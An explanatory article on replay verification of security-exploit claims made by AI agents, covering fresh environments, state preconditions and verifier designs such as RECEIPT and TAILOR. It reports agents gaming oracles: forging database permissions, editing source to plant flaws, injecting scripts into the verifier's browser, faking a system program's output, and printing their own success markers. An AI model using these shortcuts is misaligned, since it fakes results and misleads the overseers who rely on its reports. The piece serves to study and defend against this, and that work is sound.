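# Validating exploits that depend on accumulated state or multi-step setup

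## What is replay verification, and why is a fresh environment needed?

Replay verification is a way to check a claim that software has an exploitable security flaw. The claimant submits a demonstration of the attack. A program outside the claimant's control, called the replay verifier, reruns it in a separate copy of the software and decides whether the attack works.

Replay verification has become important because AI agents now make many of these claims, and they make them faster than people can check them. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it read source code, run commands and send requests to a running application, and it adjusts its plan based on the results. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple agentic bug reporter over 12 large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and collected roughly 2,700 reports. Only 121 turned out to be genuine new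 bugs. Asking an agent to do the checking helps little. Zhao and colleagues gave two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a set of false bug reports and asked for either a working demonstration or an admission that none was possible. Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%.

### Flaws, attacks and demonstrations

The CVE Program, which gives publicly known vulnerabilities their identifiers, defines a vulnerability roughly as a weakness in software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces this definition. The programme's glossary, as quoted by the vulnerability database VulDB, also allows for "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy. Conditions matter because some flaws are always present in the code but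 do harm only under a certain configuration, or once certain data exist. The conditions that must hold before an attack can work are its preconditions.

An exploit is an attack that uses a vulnerability to cause harm, such as reading a file the attacker has no right to read. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 vulnerability tasks, each with an input that already triggered the flaw, and asked for a working exploit. With standard defences off and two hours per task, the strongest model tested succeeded on 157.

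A proof of concept, or PoC, is the script, input or list of actions that the agent submits to demonstrate an exploit. How much it proves depends on what it runs against. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which breaks a security property of the code in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, which gives an attacker a new capability against a deployed system. A test in isolation may run with privileges that no outsider has, so it can succeed even when the deployed system is safe. In the paper's scan of 50 open-source projects, automatic checks accepted 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 proofs of exploitability. The goal of replay verification, as the term is used here, is to establish a proof of exploitability.

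To decide whether a PoC worked, the verifier needs an oracle, meaning an observable signal of success. *PoC-Gym* (2026) requires the PoC to print a fixed marker. Because any script can do that, a trace of the run must also show that execution reached the suspect location in the code. A stronger design uses a secret. To test for unauthorised file reading, Shakevsky and colleagues place a fresh, practically unguessable random string in a file and accept the PoC only if it returns that string. Wang and colleagues use a secret "flag" that the agent can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. Capturing the flag is necessary but not sufficient, so a second agent reviews the whole attempt to check whether it used the intended flaw or a shortcut.

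Whether obtaining a secret counts as a breach depends on who obtains it. This is defined in the threat model, a statement of who the attacker and the victim are and what each can do. A typical web threat model has an attacker who can send requests over the network and may have an ordinary account, a victim who uses the site normally, and an administrator whom everyone trusts. The application is working as intended if the administrator reads a customer's record, but it is a breach if another customer reads the same record.

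### How an oracle can fire without an exploit

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as taking shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements while violating its intended objective. The term refers to an agent's behaviour and assumes nothing about what the agent "wants".

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, report an example of this pattern from outside security. The agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the checker queried the display with a standard system program. One solution replaced that program with a script that printed the three resolutions, so the check passed even though the display did not exist. They found that frontier models could pass the check without doing the work in 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). They had told the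 models to look for shortcuts, so the figure measures how weak the checks are and is weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat unprompted. Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts in text-based games and found that explicit prohibitions reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

An agent that hunts for vulnerabilities usually has the source code and a shell, a command line on the machine that runs the target. It can use the shell to rewrite the database, edit the application's files or control the browser. This gives it unusually good opportunities to arrange by hand the end state that a real attack would produce. An oracle checks only that end state, such as whether a script ran or a secret came back, so it cannot distinguish the two.

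The agent uses the shell to learn how the application behaves from the inside, so taking it away would limit the agent. Tools that work only from the outside often make no progress. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) tested three such scanners, and the best got past start-up and login pages in only 31 of 50 applications. It therefore leaves the agent's access intact and changes the verifier.

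Their subject is cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser through a website both use. In a preliminary study with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the agent satisfied a browser-based oracle without a real exploit, in ways they sort into three classes.

- **Contaminated state or source.** The agent puts the malicious text into the application through a channel the assumed attacker does not have, for instance with a database command on the server. Or it edits the application's code and so introduces the flaw that it then "finds".
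- **A signal from inside the verifier's own browser.** The agent controls the browser automation, so it can insert the script straight into the page that the verifier is watching. The script runs, and the application's input handling has played no part in it.
- **The wrong attacker or victim.** The script arrives through the application and really runs, but in the attacker's own browser, where it harms nobody else. Or the "attacker" is an administrator, using a feature that lets administrators write custom HTML.

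Such false claims were common. When the oracle checked only for execution in the browser, the agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. The evidence comes from one agent, one model and one type of flaw, so there may well be other classes of false claim. These three classes also apply to other types of flaw. For example, a PoC that prints its own success marker is the command-line equivalent of a script inserted into the verifier's browser.

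Replay needs a fresh environment because the exploration environment, the copy in which the agent searches, may contain many changes by the end of a session, and a replay there would inherit them all. The verifier therefore keeps a separate verification environment and restores it before each replay to a trusted baseline: the code, configuration, accounts and data that the evaluator fixed before the agent began. The verifier transfers only the PoC from the exploration environment. Zhao and colleagues similarly use a separate checker that reruns each PoC in a fresh environment and has no access to the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. A reset does not stop a PoC from injecting its own signal or acting under the wrong role, because the PoC itself can include the steps for either, so Lyu and colleagues also restrict what a PoC may contain and which accounts it may use.

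A trusted baseline must also be realistic, because an environment can give a wrong answer without any tampering. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents search about 25 web applications, deploy them locally and run their PoCs there. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, but many were false positives despite the dynamic check, partly because some worked only in the test environment. One report concerned an automated workflow that would expose cloud credentials when triggered, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's GitHub credentials could trigger it. A second run in a clean copy of the same deployment would presumably have confirmed such a claim, because a fresh copy removes the agent's changes but keeps any unrealistic conditions in the original setup.

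### An invoice that must first exist in the archive

The drawback of a fresh environment is easiest to see in an invented example. A web application for invoices has an administrator and many ordinary users, who may each read only their own invoices. The administrator can switch on an archiving feature, which is off by default. Once it is on, users can archive their own invoices. The ordinary invoice page checks that the reader owns the invoice, but the archive page does not, so anyone with a low-privilege account can read other people's archived invoices.

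In the threat model, the attacker is a low-privilege user and the victim is the invoice's owner. The administrator is trusted, and the attacker controls neither the administrator's account nor the owner's. The oracle uses a random secret that the evaluator writes into one of the owner's invoices. The verifier accepts the PoC if the secret appears in the attacker's session.

The exploit has a setup and a trigger. The setup establishes the preconditions. The administrator enables archiving, and the owner archives the invoice. The trigger is the single request the attacker then uses to read the invoice. In the exploration environment, the agent has everyone's passwords. It finds a real flaw by performing the setup as the administrator and owner, then switching to the attacker's account and sending the request, which returns the secret.

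A second agent, or the same agent in another run, might overlook the archive page. Instead, it opens the database and adds a row to the permissions table that lets the attacker's account read the owner's invoice. It then logs in as the attacker, opens the ordinary invoice page and gets the secret too. That page has no flaw, because the application correctly applied a permission that no attacker could have granted.

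Both agents submit their final request as a PoC, and the verifier restores the baseline.

| | Forged permission | Archived invoice |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent left behind | A database row, written directly | Archiving on, invoice in the archive |
| Request before the reset | Returns the secret | Returns the secret |
| What the reset does | Deletes the row | Turns archiving off, puts the invoice back |
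| Request after the reset | No secret | No secret |
| Right verdict | Reject | Accept |

The reset removed both the forged permission row and the legitimately archived invoice, so the oracle's evidence is now the same for both claims. The verifier must restore the invoice without restoring the forged permission.

Copying the agent's database into the verification environment would bring back both. Searching the data for suspicious entries would not reliably separate them, because an agent with database access can also mark an invoice as archived by editing the row directly, and the result may be identical to what the archive button writes. A change counts as contamination because of the channel it came through, which the row may not record.

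Contamination means a change made through a channel that the assumed attacker does not have. A low-privilege attacker has no administrator password, so on a strict reading, even the agent's normal clicks as administrator and owner are contamination. The archived invoice is legitimate because real administrators and owners would produce one in the ordinary course of business, and the attacker only has to wait for it. But Lyu and colleagues require the attacker's script to create all the state it needs through the application's web interface, which this attacker cannot do. The true claim therefore fails unless the baseline happens to have archiving on and an invoice in the archive.

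Such preconditions make web flaws hard to reproduce. According to *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), which presents a system for reproducing publicly known vulnerabilities, public descriptions rarely give the complete preconditions, and the usual difficulty with web applications is building up and maintaining their state.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can confirm a claim that is not a real exploit (a false acceptance), as it would if the replay ran with the forged permission still in place. It can also reject a real exploit (a false rejection), as happened with the archived invoice after the reset. Restoring too little state leads to false rejections, and restoring too much leads to false acceptances. Lyu and colleagues warn that their verifier could accept false claims if its snapshot holds state that a clean deployment would not have.

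Detection power measures the damage from false rejections. It is the share of the real exploits found by the agent that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts $A$ of them and refuses $R$, detection power is

$$\frac{A}{A+R}.$$

Suppose an agent submits 50 claims, of which 20 are real, and the verifier accepts 15 real claims and 1 false one. It has made one false acceptance and five false rejections, and its detection power is 15/20, or 75%. Both kinds of error matter, because either one alone is trivial to avoid. For example, a verifier that rejects every claim makes no false acceptances, but its detection power is zero.

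Tightening a check can make it reject valid work without anyone noticing. Zhong and colleagues had one agent attack a benchmark's checks and another patch them, and kept a patch only if a legitimate solution still passed. On a benchmark for GPU code, they used only one reference solution to save effort. The patching agent blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the real hacks, but the reference solution still passed because it didn't load code that way.

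Detection power is also narrower than recall, which studies of vulnerability discovery report more often. Shakevsky and colleagues define recall as the fraction of a benchmark's known vulnerabilities that the system detects. Recall therefore falls when the agent never notices a flaw, even though the verifier is not at fault. Detection power counts only the flaws the agent did find, so measuring it requires checking by some other method which of the rejected claims were real. This separate check is needed because, as Shakevsky and colleagues point out, a rejected proof shows only that this particular proof failed to demonstrate the attack. The archive page, for example, is as open after the reset as it was before.

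## What can an exploit depend on besides the attacker's final request?

The invoice exploit needed archiving to be switched on and the owner's invoice to be in the archive. Other exploits need a logged-in browser, a particular database server, or two requests arriving at almost the same moment. Whether a replay in a fresh copy can work depends largely on who can normally create each precondition and whether that precondition survives a reset.

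| Precondition | Who can normally create it | What a reset does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and privileges | Anyone, if registration is open; otherwise an administrator | Deletes accounts and roles added since the baseline | The attacker's and the owner's accounts |
| Stored data and its ownership | The user who owns the data | Deletes it or changes it back | The owner's archived invoice |
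| Sessions and tokens | Anyone who can log in | Usually makes them invalid | The attacker's logged-in session |
| Configuration and connected services | An administrator, or whoever installs the software | Returns them to the baseline | Archiving switched on |
| Internal process state | Often anyone who can send enough requests | Destroys it when the program restarts | None |
| Time and concurrency | Nobody can create elapsed time; an attacker can often send simultaneous requests | Removes data that has aged, and cannot repeat exact timing | None |
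| Other people's actions | Only those people | Undoes the results, and nobody is there to act again | The administrator enables archiving and the owner archives the invoice |

These kinds of dependency overlap. The archived invoice is stored data, but it exists only because the owner acted, and the owner could act only because the administrator had changed the configuration. So a verifier that rebuilds preconditions must also rebuild them in the right order.

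### Accounts, stored data and sessions

If a site lets anyone register, the attacker can create an account as part of the attack, and a PoC can do the same in the verification environment. If only an administrator can create accounts, or the exploit needs a special role, the replay fails unless the baseline already includes a suitable account.

Stored data causes more trouble, because an exploit that reads, changes or deletes someone else's data needs that data to exist. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that reproduced 428 of 841 publicly known vulnerabilities from their CVE entries. In one case study, a flaw let anyone delete a dataset from an application without logging in. A new installation may have no dataset to delete, so the request would do nothing and the flaw would seem not to exist. The verification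 script therefore inserts a legitimate dataset, sends the deletion request and checks that the dataset is gone from the database.

Sometimes the attacker also has to know something about the data. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* describes a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform whose newsletter unsubscribe links contain a long identifier for the subscriber. The server checks nothing else, so anyone who has the identifier can unsubscribe that person with a single request and no login. The attack works only if the person is subscribed and the attacker has learnt the identifier. If a fresh copy of Ghost recreates the subscriber, it will presumably assign a different identifier, and a PoC that hardcodes the old one will fail.

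With the Ghost flaw, a missing precondition could also cause a false acceptance. The server answers the request with a redirect that doesn't indicate the subscriber's status, so a verifier that checked only this response could accept an attack that had changed nothing. The system instead reads the subscriber's record before and after the request.

A website uses a session to recognise a user who has logged in. Typically the server keeps a record of the login and the browser holds a matching secret in a cookie. A reset deletes the server's record, so a PoC that includes a copied cookie fails, while one that logs in again works. Other applications issue a signed token and check only its signature and expiry date. Such a token can still work after a reset if the baseline uses the same signing key.

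*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* labels ten real vulnerabilities by the kind of state they need: six depend on sessions, cookies or tokens, three on who owns a resource or what an access policy allows, and one on how a server processes messages. These examples illustrate the kinds of state but don't show how common each one is, because all ten came from cases that the system had already reproduced.

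### Configuration and connected services

Some flaws exist only in certain installations. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) had five experienced analysts try to reproduce publicly reported flaws in Linux software. Three flaws in coreutils, a basic set of command-line tools, existed only in a patch added by the Linux distributor SUSE. The reports named a vulnerable version of coreutils, but that version was safe on Ubuntu, which didn't have the patch. A flaw in the programming language PHP appeared only if the analyst had compiled PHP with an optional graphics library.

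A web application may also need a database, a mail server or an outside login provider. An installation without them can start normally and answer requests, yet never reach the vulnerable code.

Replay is likely to reject a valid exploit when the agent changes a setting during exploration, as it did when it switched on archiving, and then finds a flaw that depends on the change. Settings that the evaluator chose are the same in both environments, because both start from the same baseline. If one of those settings hides a flaw, the agent is unlikely to find it, which lowers recall rather than causing a false rejection.

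### Process state, timing and other people

A running program keeps much of its state in memory, including caches, counters, open connections and the layout of the memory itself. Restoring the database does not restore this state. The state behind one crash in the MySQL database server, for example, built up over four test cases. For web applications, *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* cites JAEX, a tool that exposes flaws in Java programs by manipulating objects that several requests share. The attacker can often create such state with ordinary requests, but it is hard to find out which earlier requests mattered because both the agent and the evaluator may have overlooked them.

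An exploit can depend on timing through a race condition or through elapsed time. In a race condition, two operations overlap and the program handles the overlap badly, as when a shop accepts the same gift voucher twice because the second request arrives before the first has marked the voucher as spent. A PoC that sends both requests can still miss the moment on a given run, so one failed replay is weak evidence against the claim. As an example of elapsed time, if the invoice application moved invoices to the archive after 90 days, a fresh copy with only new invoices would have an empty archive, and no request from the attacker could fill it.

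An exploit can depend on what other people did before the attack or what they do during it. The owner archived the invoice before the attack, and the application stored the result. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), the victim must act during the attack. The attacker prepares a web page that makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, so the attack can be observed only if a logged-in victim opens the page.

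*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* reports a CSRF case in which an agent sent the forged request directly, without the victim's browser, and claimed success. The verifier rightly rejected the claim, because the request showed only that the server would accept it, and a CSRF attack has to make the victim's browser send the request. The role separation that Lyu and colleagues enforce serves a similar purpose for cross-site scripting.

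### How common is such dependence?

*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* gives the most direct count of how often exploits depend on existing state. Its system, TAILOR, prepares the required state before attempting the exploit. The paper tested TAILOR on 200 known vulnerabilities, 157 of them in web software. TAILOR retained enough of its attack record to analyse for 112 of the 157, and 93 of those 112 records (83%) listed concrete state requirements.

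Some of these needed only basic preparation, so the number that involved several actors is a better guide to cases like the archived invoice. Before planning an attack, TAILOR checks whether the vulnerability depends on several roles or on particular business data. It kept the result for 86 cases, 19 of which (22%) involved several actors. This figure does not distinguish between an attacker who can register both accounts and one who needs an administrator's help, so we can't treat it as the share of exploits that a clean replay would wrongly reject.

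TAILOR reproduced 79 of the 93 state-dependent vulnerabilities, or 84.9%. This rate is weak evidence that state is a minor obstacle, because the 112 retained cases are a very favourable sample. They include 91 of TAILOR's 93 web successes, and TAILOR reproduced only 2 of the other 45 web vulnerabilities. Many attempts failed while TAILOR was still building the environment, and these presumably left no attack record to include in the sample.

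The published figures allow rough bounds. The paper gives no state labels for the 45 missing cases, which comprise 43 failures and 2 successes. The success rate on state-dependent cases is lowest if all 43 failures depended on state and the 2 successes did not:

$$\frac{79}{93+43} \approx 58\%.$$

It is highest if the reverse is true:

$$\frac{79+2}{93+2} \approx 85\%.$$

The paper's reported 84.9% is therefore close to the best case. If state dependence were as common among the missing cases as among the retained ones, the rate would be about 62%.

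The same gap affects the estimate of how common state dependence is. Across all 157 web vulnerabilities, the share could be anywhere from 59%, if none of the missing cases depended on state, to 88%, if all of them did. That is a majority either way, but the test set is not typical because its designers favoured vulnerabilities with complex requirements. They took 89 of the 200 from the collection of Ullah and colleagues, and the earlier system had failed to reproduce 79 of those. The labels also come from the records of a system built to look for state requirements, which may have recorded some that were unnecessary. The paper's list of what counts as state covers accounts and privileges, credentials, sessions and tokens, but not timing, so races may be missing from the count.

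What an exploit depends on also varies with the type of flaw. By default, TAILOR treats broken access control as needing a plan that covers actors, resources and policies, CSRF as often needing one, and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, as not needing one. The system can override these design assumptions. A flaw that needs no second actor may still need a login and a working database.

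### What happens when preconditions are missing

SQL injection was the hardest type in an earlier study for those reasons. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 80 known web vulnerabilities of seven types and built a working container and PoC for each by hand. They screened 20 agents on three vulnerabilities and kept the best three, OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI. They ran each agent with three models from the first half of 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the full task, an agent received only the source code and the vulnerability's description, and had to build the environment, find the flaw and exploit it within an hour and a $5 budget. The agents could not use a browser.

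The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5% of the vulnerabilities within three attempts. In a separate task, the same combination received the results of the earlier stages, including the exact location of the flaw. It wrote a PoC that ran without errors in 70% of cases but triggered the vulnerability in only 21% of cases. A verifier that treated an error-free run as success would have accepted most of the failed PoCs.

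The agent's success rate was lower for types of flaw that need a more complex installation. It reproduced 63% of the prototype pollution cases, which are flaws in JavaScript libraries and usually need only the library and its dependencies. It reproduced 16% of the cross-site scripting cases and 15% of the server-side request forgery cases, in which an attacker makes the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. It reproduced none of the 12 SQL injection cases and managed to set up the environment for only one of them. Liu and colleagues attribute the low figures to applications with several components, where the agent had to configure a database, a front end and other services and import data.

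The cases also differed in ways other than complexity. The agent reproduced 60% of the CSRF cases, which involve running web services, and the researchers attribute this partly to clear descriptions. The percentages also suggest there were only about five CSRF cases and eight prototype pollution cases.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took the 12 SQL injection cases and varied only the help with authentication. They gave the agent a valid login token, told it to log in by itself, or gave it no help. With a token, the nine combinations of agent and model triggered the vulnerability in 50% of cases on average. The average fell to 28% when they had to log in themselves and to 3% without help. (These averages come from the paper's table. Its text gives the first drop as 33.3%, which the table does not support.) Because the vulnerabilities were the same throughout, this is good evidence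 that a missing session can make a real flaw look unexploitable.

The absolute rates are out of date. TAILOR, using a 2026 model, a browser and up to $10 per web vulnerability, reproduced 24 of 31 cross-site scripting cases, although the test sets differ too much for a direct comparison. Both studies also measure how well an agent can meet preconditions from a public description. A replay verifier starts with a PoC from an agent that has already met them, so it may need to guess much less.

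The 2018 study examined how much reports leave to guesswork. Mu and colleagues sampled 368 memory errors, flaws that let an attacker corrupt a program's memory, from reports published over 17 years. The analysts first followed the reports and everything they linked to, filling any gaps with sensible defaults such as the standard installation commands, and reproduced 202 of the 368 (54.9%). They then spent another 2,000 hours on the failures and reproduced 151 more, raising the total to 95.9%.

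Nearly every report left something out. Installation options were missing for 95% of the vulnerabilities and configuration details for 88%, but the defaults usually worked. Among the cases that failed at first and that analysts later reproduced, the default installation was wrong in 43 and the default configuration in only 6. The default method of triggering the flaw was wrong most often, in 74 cases. For example, an analyst might run a PoC file and see nothing happen because the file only generated an input for another program. These counts come from memory errors in Linux programs, so they probably understate the role of configuration and stored data in web applications, which have more of both.

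The study also shows that a failed reproduction doesn't prove a reported vulnerability is false. The first pass failed on 166 vulnerabilities, and 151 of those (91%) later proved reproducible. The proportion would be far lower for an AI agent's claims, because many of those are false, whereas these flaws had already been through public reporting. But the analysts were experts who had followed every available reference, and their failures were still due more to missing details than to the software.

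## How can the proof of concept create its own starting conditions?

A PoC can include the setup as well as the trigger. If a flaw needs a page and an uploaded file, the PoC can create the page and upload the file before it sends the request that exploits the flaw. The fresh copy then needs nothing from the exploration environment. Lyu and colleagues made this the central rule of RECEIPT, their verifier for cross-site scripting. The attacker's part of the PoC must create any state the exploit needs beyond the baseline, and must do so during the replay and through the application's own web interface. Most of RECEIPT's design blocks every other way of creating that state.

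### How RECEIPT replays a claim

RECEIPT runs two instances of the application, each in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. In the exploration instance, the agent has a shell, the source code, a browser and the passwords for every account the evaluator created. The agent's changes accumulate there unless it asks for a reset. Only the verifier controls the verification instance. A submission interface connects the two instances and accepts an attacker script, the address of a page for the victim to open, and a list of victim actions. The agent cannot transfer a forged database row or an edited source file to the verification instance, because the interface has no field for either.

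RECEIPT restores the verification instance to a fresh snapshot before every attempt. Otherwise a submission could succeed only because of what earlier submissions left behind, and fail when a maintainer replayed it alone. Fresh snapshots also help honest claims, because some tests destroy the conditions they depend on. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested agents on AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws, in which an ordinary operation breaks an application's own rules about who may do what. In one run, an agent had to test whether a user could delete someone else's passkey, a stored login credential. It first deleted the passkey from the owner's session, so there was nothing left to delete when it tried as the other user. Restoring a snapshot between the two attempts would have put the passkey back.

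The attacker script may contain any code, so it can loop, parse responses and choose its next request based on them. RECEIPT restricts where the script runs, placing it in a third container connected only to the verification instance's private network. From there the script can send web requests and read the responses, but it cannot reach the application's shell, database or files. It therefore cannot use the replay to repeat the tampering that the reset has just undone.

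*OpenAnt* (2026), a system that looks for vulnerabilities with language models, places nearly the same limits on the attacker, who can only use a browser and has no server access, no administrator credentials and no ability to change server files. However, at the stage where a model reasons about whether an attack would work, these limits are instructions that the model may overlook. In RECEIPT's container, a script that tries to open the database gets an error.

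The victim's side runs in a real browser, where an agent allowed to run arbitrary code could insert its script directly into the page. RECEIPT therefore accepts only a fixed list of actions, such as click, fill, select, scroll and wait, each aimed at an element of the page, and performs them as ordinary user input. It also handles the victim's login and strips login details and session tokens from the submitted address, so a PoC can't replace the victim with an account that suits the agent better.

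The agent knows every password from its exploration, so it could write the administrator's password into the attacker script. RECEIPT makes such passwords useless by setting different ones in the verification instance. The restriction applies only to the credentials the script starts with. A script that gains administrator rights by exploiting a real flaw during the replay keeps them, because a verifier that forbade all administrator actions would reject every exploit that works by gaining those rights and then using them. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle in Vela, a benchmark of 44 web vulnerabilities. The attacker always starts with the same privileges, and any gained by exploitation count as part of the attack.

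The last part of the design is a single-use token. RECEIPT installs a function in the victim's browser before the page loads, and the function reports any call from a script on the page. RECEIPT then generates a random token and runs the attacker script with it. The victim's browser opens the page and performs the actions, and RECEIPT accepts the claim only if a script on the page calls the function with that token. A script that was in the page all along or left over from another attempt would not have the right token.

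Cross-site scripting delivers something to the victim, so the token travels from the attacker to the victim. For data theft, the secret has to travel from the victim to the attacker. The verifier in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, accepts a claim of SQL injection only if the PoC can read a random string from the database. The oracle in the invoice example works the same way.

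### Why the rule shows that an attacker can reach the state

Let $s_0$ be the baseline and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the requests that the attacker script sends. The application's code, $f$, turns each state and request into a new state:

$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, r_i).$$

The script builds each request from the attacker's own credentials, whatever the agent wrote into the script, and the responses to earlier requests. If a real attacker could know everything the agent wrote in, a real attacker could send the same requests. $f$ is the original code, because the agent's edits exist only in the exploration instance. The replay therefore demonstrates how the assumed attacker can reach the final state $s_n$ from the baseline.

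The verifier doesn't need to check the data for signs of tampering, because the script can create data through only one channel during the replay.

The condition on what the agent writes into the script is easy to break, because an agent with a shell can copy secrets as well as change data. Giving the two instances different passwords prevents the most obvious case, a copied password. Some applications also sign their login tokens with a key, and this key should differ between instances too. Otherwise, a script containing it could forge an administrator's token and the application would accept it.

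A successful replay also doesn't show whether the attacker was allowed to do what the script did. Bajaj and colleagues describe a report about a third-party application that had access to two users' accounts. The agent concluded that one user could now reach the other's data, but the business rules already gave both users access to the same data. Every step of a replay could have succeeded without breaking those rules. This matters less for cross-site scripting, because running a stranger's script in a victim's browser is harmful in almost any application. The evaluator of an access-control exploit has to state in advance who may read what.

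The rule also applies to smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent attacks contracts on a local test chain, and a grader replays its transactions on a clean chain and checks the outcome there. The software also restricts "unsafe" remote commands. Test chains typically have commands that real users don't, such as one that sets an account's balance. Using these would be equivalent to editing the database. Since users normally change a contract's state by sending transactions, the replayed transactions include both the setup and the trigger.

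EVMbench replays the transactions one after another, and OpenAI notes that behaviour that depends on precise timing is therefore out of scope. RECEIPT's attacker script, by contrast, can send two requests at once and retry if they don't overlap. An exploit that needs a 90-day-old invoice would still fail under either design.

### Why the script must read the responses

A PoC that contains only the final successful request can fail on replay because earlier requests created the state it needs. Yang, Hu and colleagues observed this while studying agents that carry out a user's instructions by calling a service's operations directly instead of using its web pages. They tested a practice application with a deliberate flaw that lets a customer get a refund without returning the item. The user's request specified only the last step, the submission, but the agent first looked up the order and initiated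 a return, and the refund went through. Replaying the submission alone had no effect, while replaying the full sequence of lookup, return and submission worked. A replay verifier that received only the submission would have rejected a real flaw.

Replaying a complete recording of the requests can also fail, because it repeats old values such as session cookies, identifiers and nonces (one-time values that many sites put in their forms to block forged requests). A working script logs in, keeps the cookie it receives, reads the order number from the response and uses it in the next request.

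Looking values up during the replay also strengthens the proof. A flaw in Graylog, an application for managing log files, let a user with read-only rights create an access token for an administrator's account. Yang, Xu and colleagues explain that the application checked whether the user could create tokens but not whether the token was for somebody else. The attack needs the administrator's user identifier, which is public. If the script looks the identifier up from the attacker's account, the replay shows that an attacker could have learnt it. If the script hard-codes the identifier, the agent may have taken it from the database, and the replay would still succeed as long as both instances use the same value.

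An evaluator can test for this by changing the values. When Yang, Xu and colleagues built AnonVul, they replayed each reference PoC from a fresh state, then again with different user identities and objects but the same roles, permissions and workflow, and required the exploit to have the same effect each time. Human reviewers had also checked these PoCs, so we can't tell from the results how many otherwise valid PoCs from agents would fail the test. They also replayed every PoC that agents submitted during the evaluation, and the outcomes always matched those from the live session. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about exploits whose preconditions are missing from the baseline, because AnonVul's environments already contained the accounts and data that each flaw required.

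Agents can write PoCs of this kind. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a system of agents the location and type of 40 known web vulnerabilities. The system tried to exploit each one and then wrote instructions for reproducing each success. It exploited 12, and the instructions for 11 worked in a fresh environment. Where necessary, they included steps such as extracting a nonce. For the twelfth, the session log contained the right commands, but the written instructions departed from them and added steps that didn't fit. A verifier given only the written instructions would have rejected a real exploit because of a copying error. RECEIPT reduces this risk by returning structured feedback when it rejects a claim, so the agent can correct the script and resubmit it. The AXE experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

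The verifier can also do some of the reconstruction. TAILOR, the system in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, runs short, self-contained PoCs directly. For attacks that depend on a multi-step workflow, an agent uses the saved evidence to rebuild the workflow as an ordered series of steps. This could make an incomplete PoC work, much as the agent in the refund case supplied the missing steps, but the result then depends partly on what a model does during verification. RECEIPT leaves all of that work to the exploration agent, and its verifier only runs a finished script. Lyu and colleagues call the verdict deterministic for a given snapshot, threat model and PoC, which is true if the application and the script behave the same way each time. They may not when the exploit depends on a race condition.

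### A multi-step setup in Docmost

One of the flaws that RECEIPT confirmed, which the maintainers have since patched, was in Docmost, an open-source wiki. Docmost let users attach SVG files to their pages. These images can contain scripts, so a site shouldn't display untrusted ones directly in a visitor's browser. Docmost's public service for profile pictures and logos did display files directly, but it was meant only for safe formats such as JPG. The service didn't thoroughly check the requested file's location, so an attacker could make it serve an attachment stored elsewhere.

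The fresh copy contained none of the attacker's files, so the attacker script had to build everything in order:

1. It logged in with the attacker's account and created content in the wiki.
2. It uploaded a harmless file and noted the storage identifier that Docmost assigned.
3. It uploaded the SVG file with the script inside.
4. It used the identifier to construct an address at which the picture service would serve the SVG file.

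The victim opened the address in a separate browser that held no data from the attacker's session. The list of further actions was empty because the script ran as soon as the browser displayed the file.

An agent might leave a step like the harmless upload out of its report, because the upload triggers nothing and only reveals an address that a later step needs. If the agent had copied that address from its exploration session, the address might have pointed to a location that didn't exist in the fresh copy.

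An agent with a shell could have skipped most of this by writing the SVG file directly into the server's storage, and the victim's browser would still have run the script. That shortcut was unavailable in the verification instance, so the successful replay showed that an ordinary user could upload the file, get the public service to display it and reach another person's browser.

### Applying the rule to the invoice

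RECEIPT's oracle checks for scripts in a browser, so the invoice flaw would need a different oracle, namely the random secret in the owner's invoice. Lyu and colleagues suggest similar changes for other types of flaw, though they tested only cross-site scripting.

With this oracle, the rule correctly rejects the forged permission because the attacker script cannot write the deleted row back into the database.

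The proof of concept for the archived invoice also fails, even though the exploit is real. The script logs in as the low-privilege attacker, but archiving is switched off. Only the administrator can switch it on, and the administrator's password from the exploration session no longer works. No sequence of requests from this attacker can create the precondition.

Attackers can sometimes change settings themselves. Sajadi and colleagues describe a real vulnerability in which the attacker must first use a part of the application that changes its configuration and loosens its restrictions, then call the vulnerable function. Their system kept calling the vulnerable function directly and failed. A PoC with both steps would satisfy RECEIPT's rule, because the attacker makes the change through the application. Whether a PoC can rely on a changed setting therefore depends on who can change it in that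 particular application.

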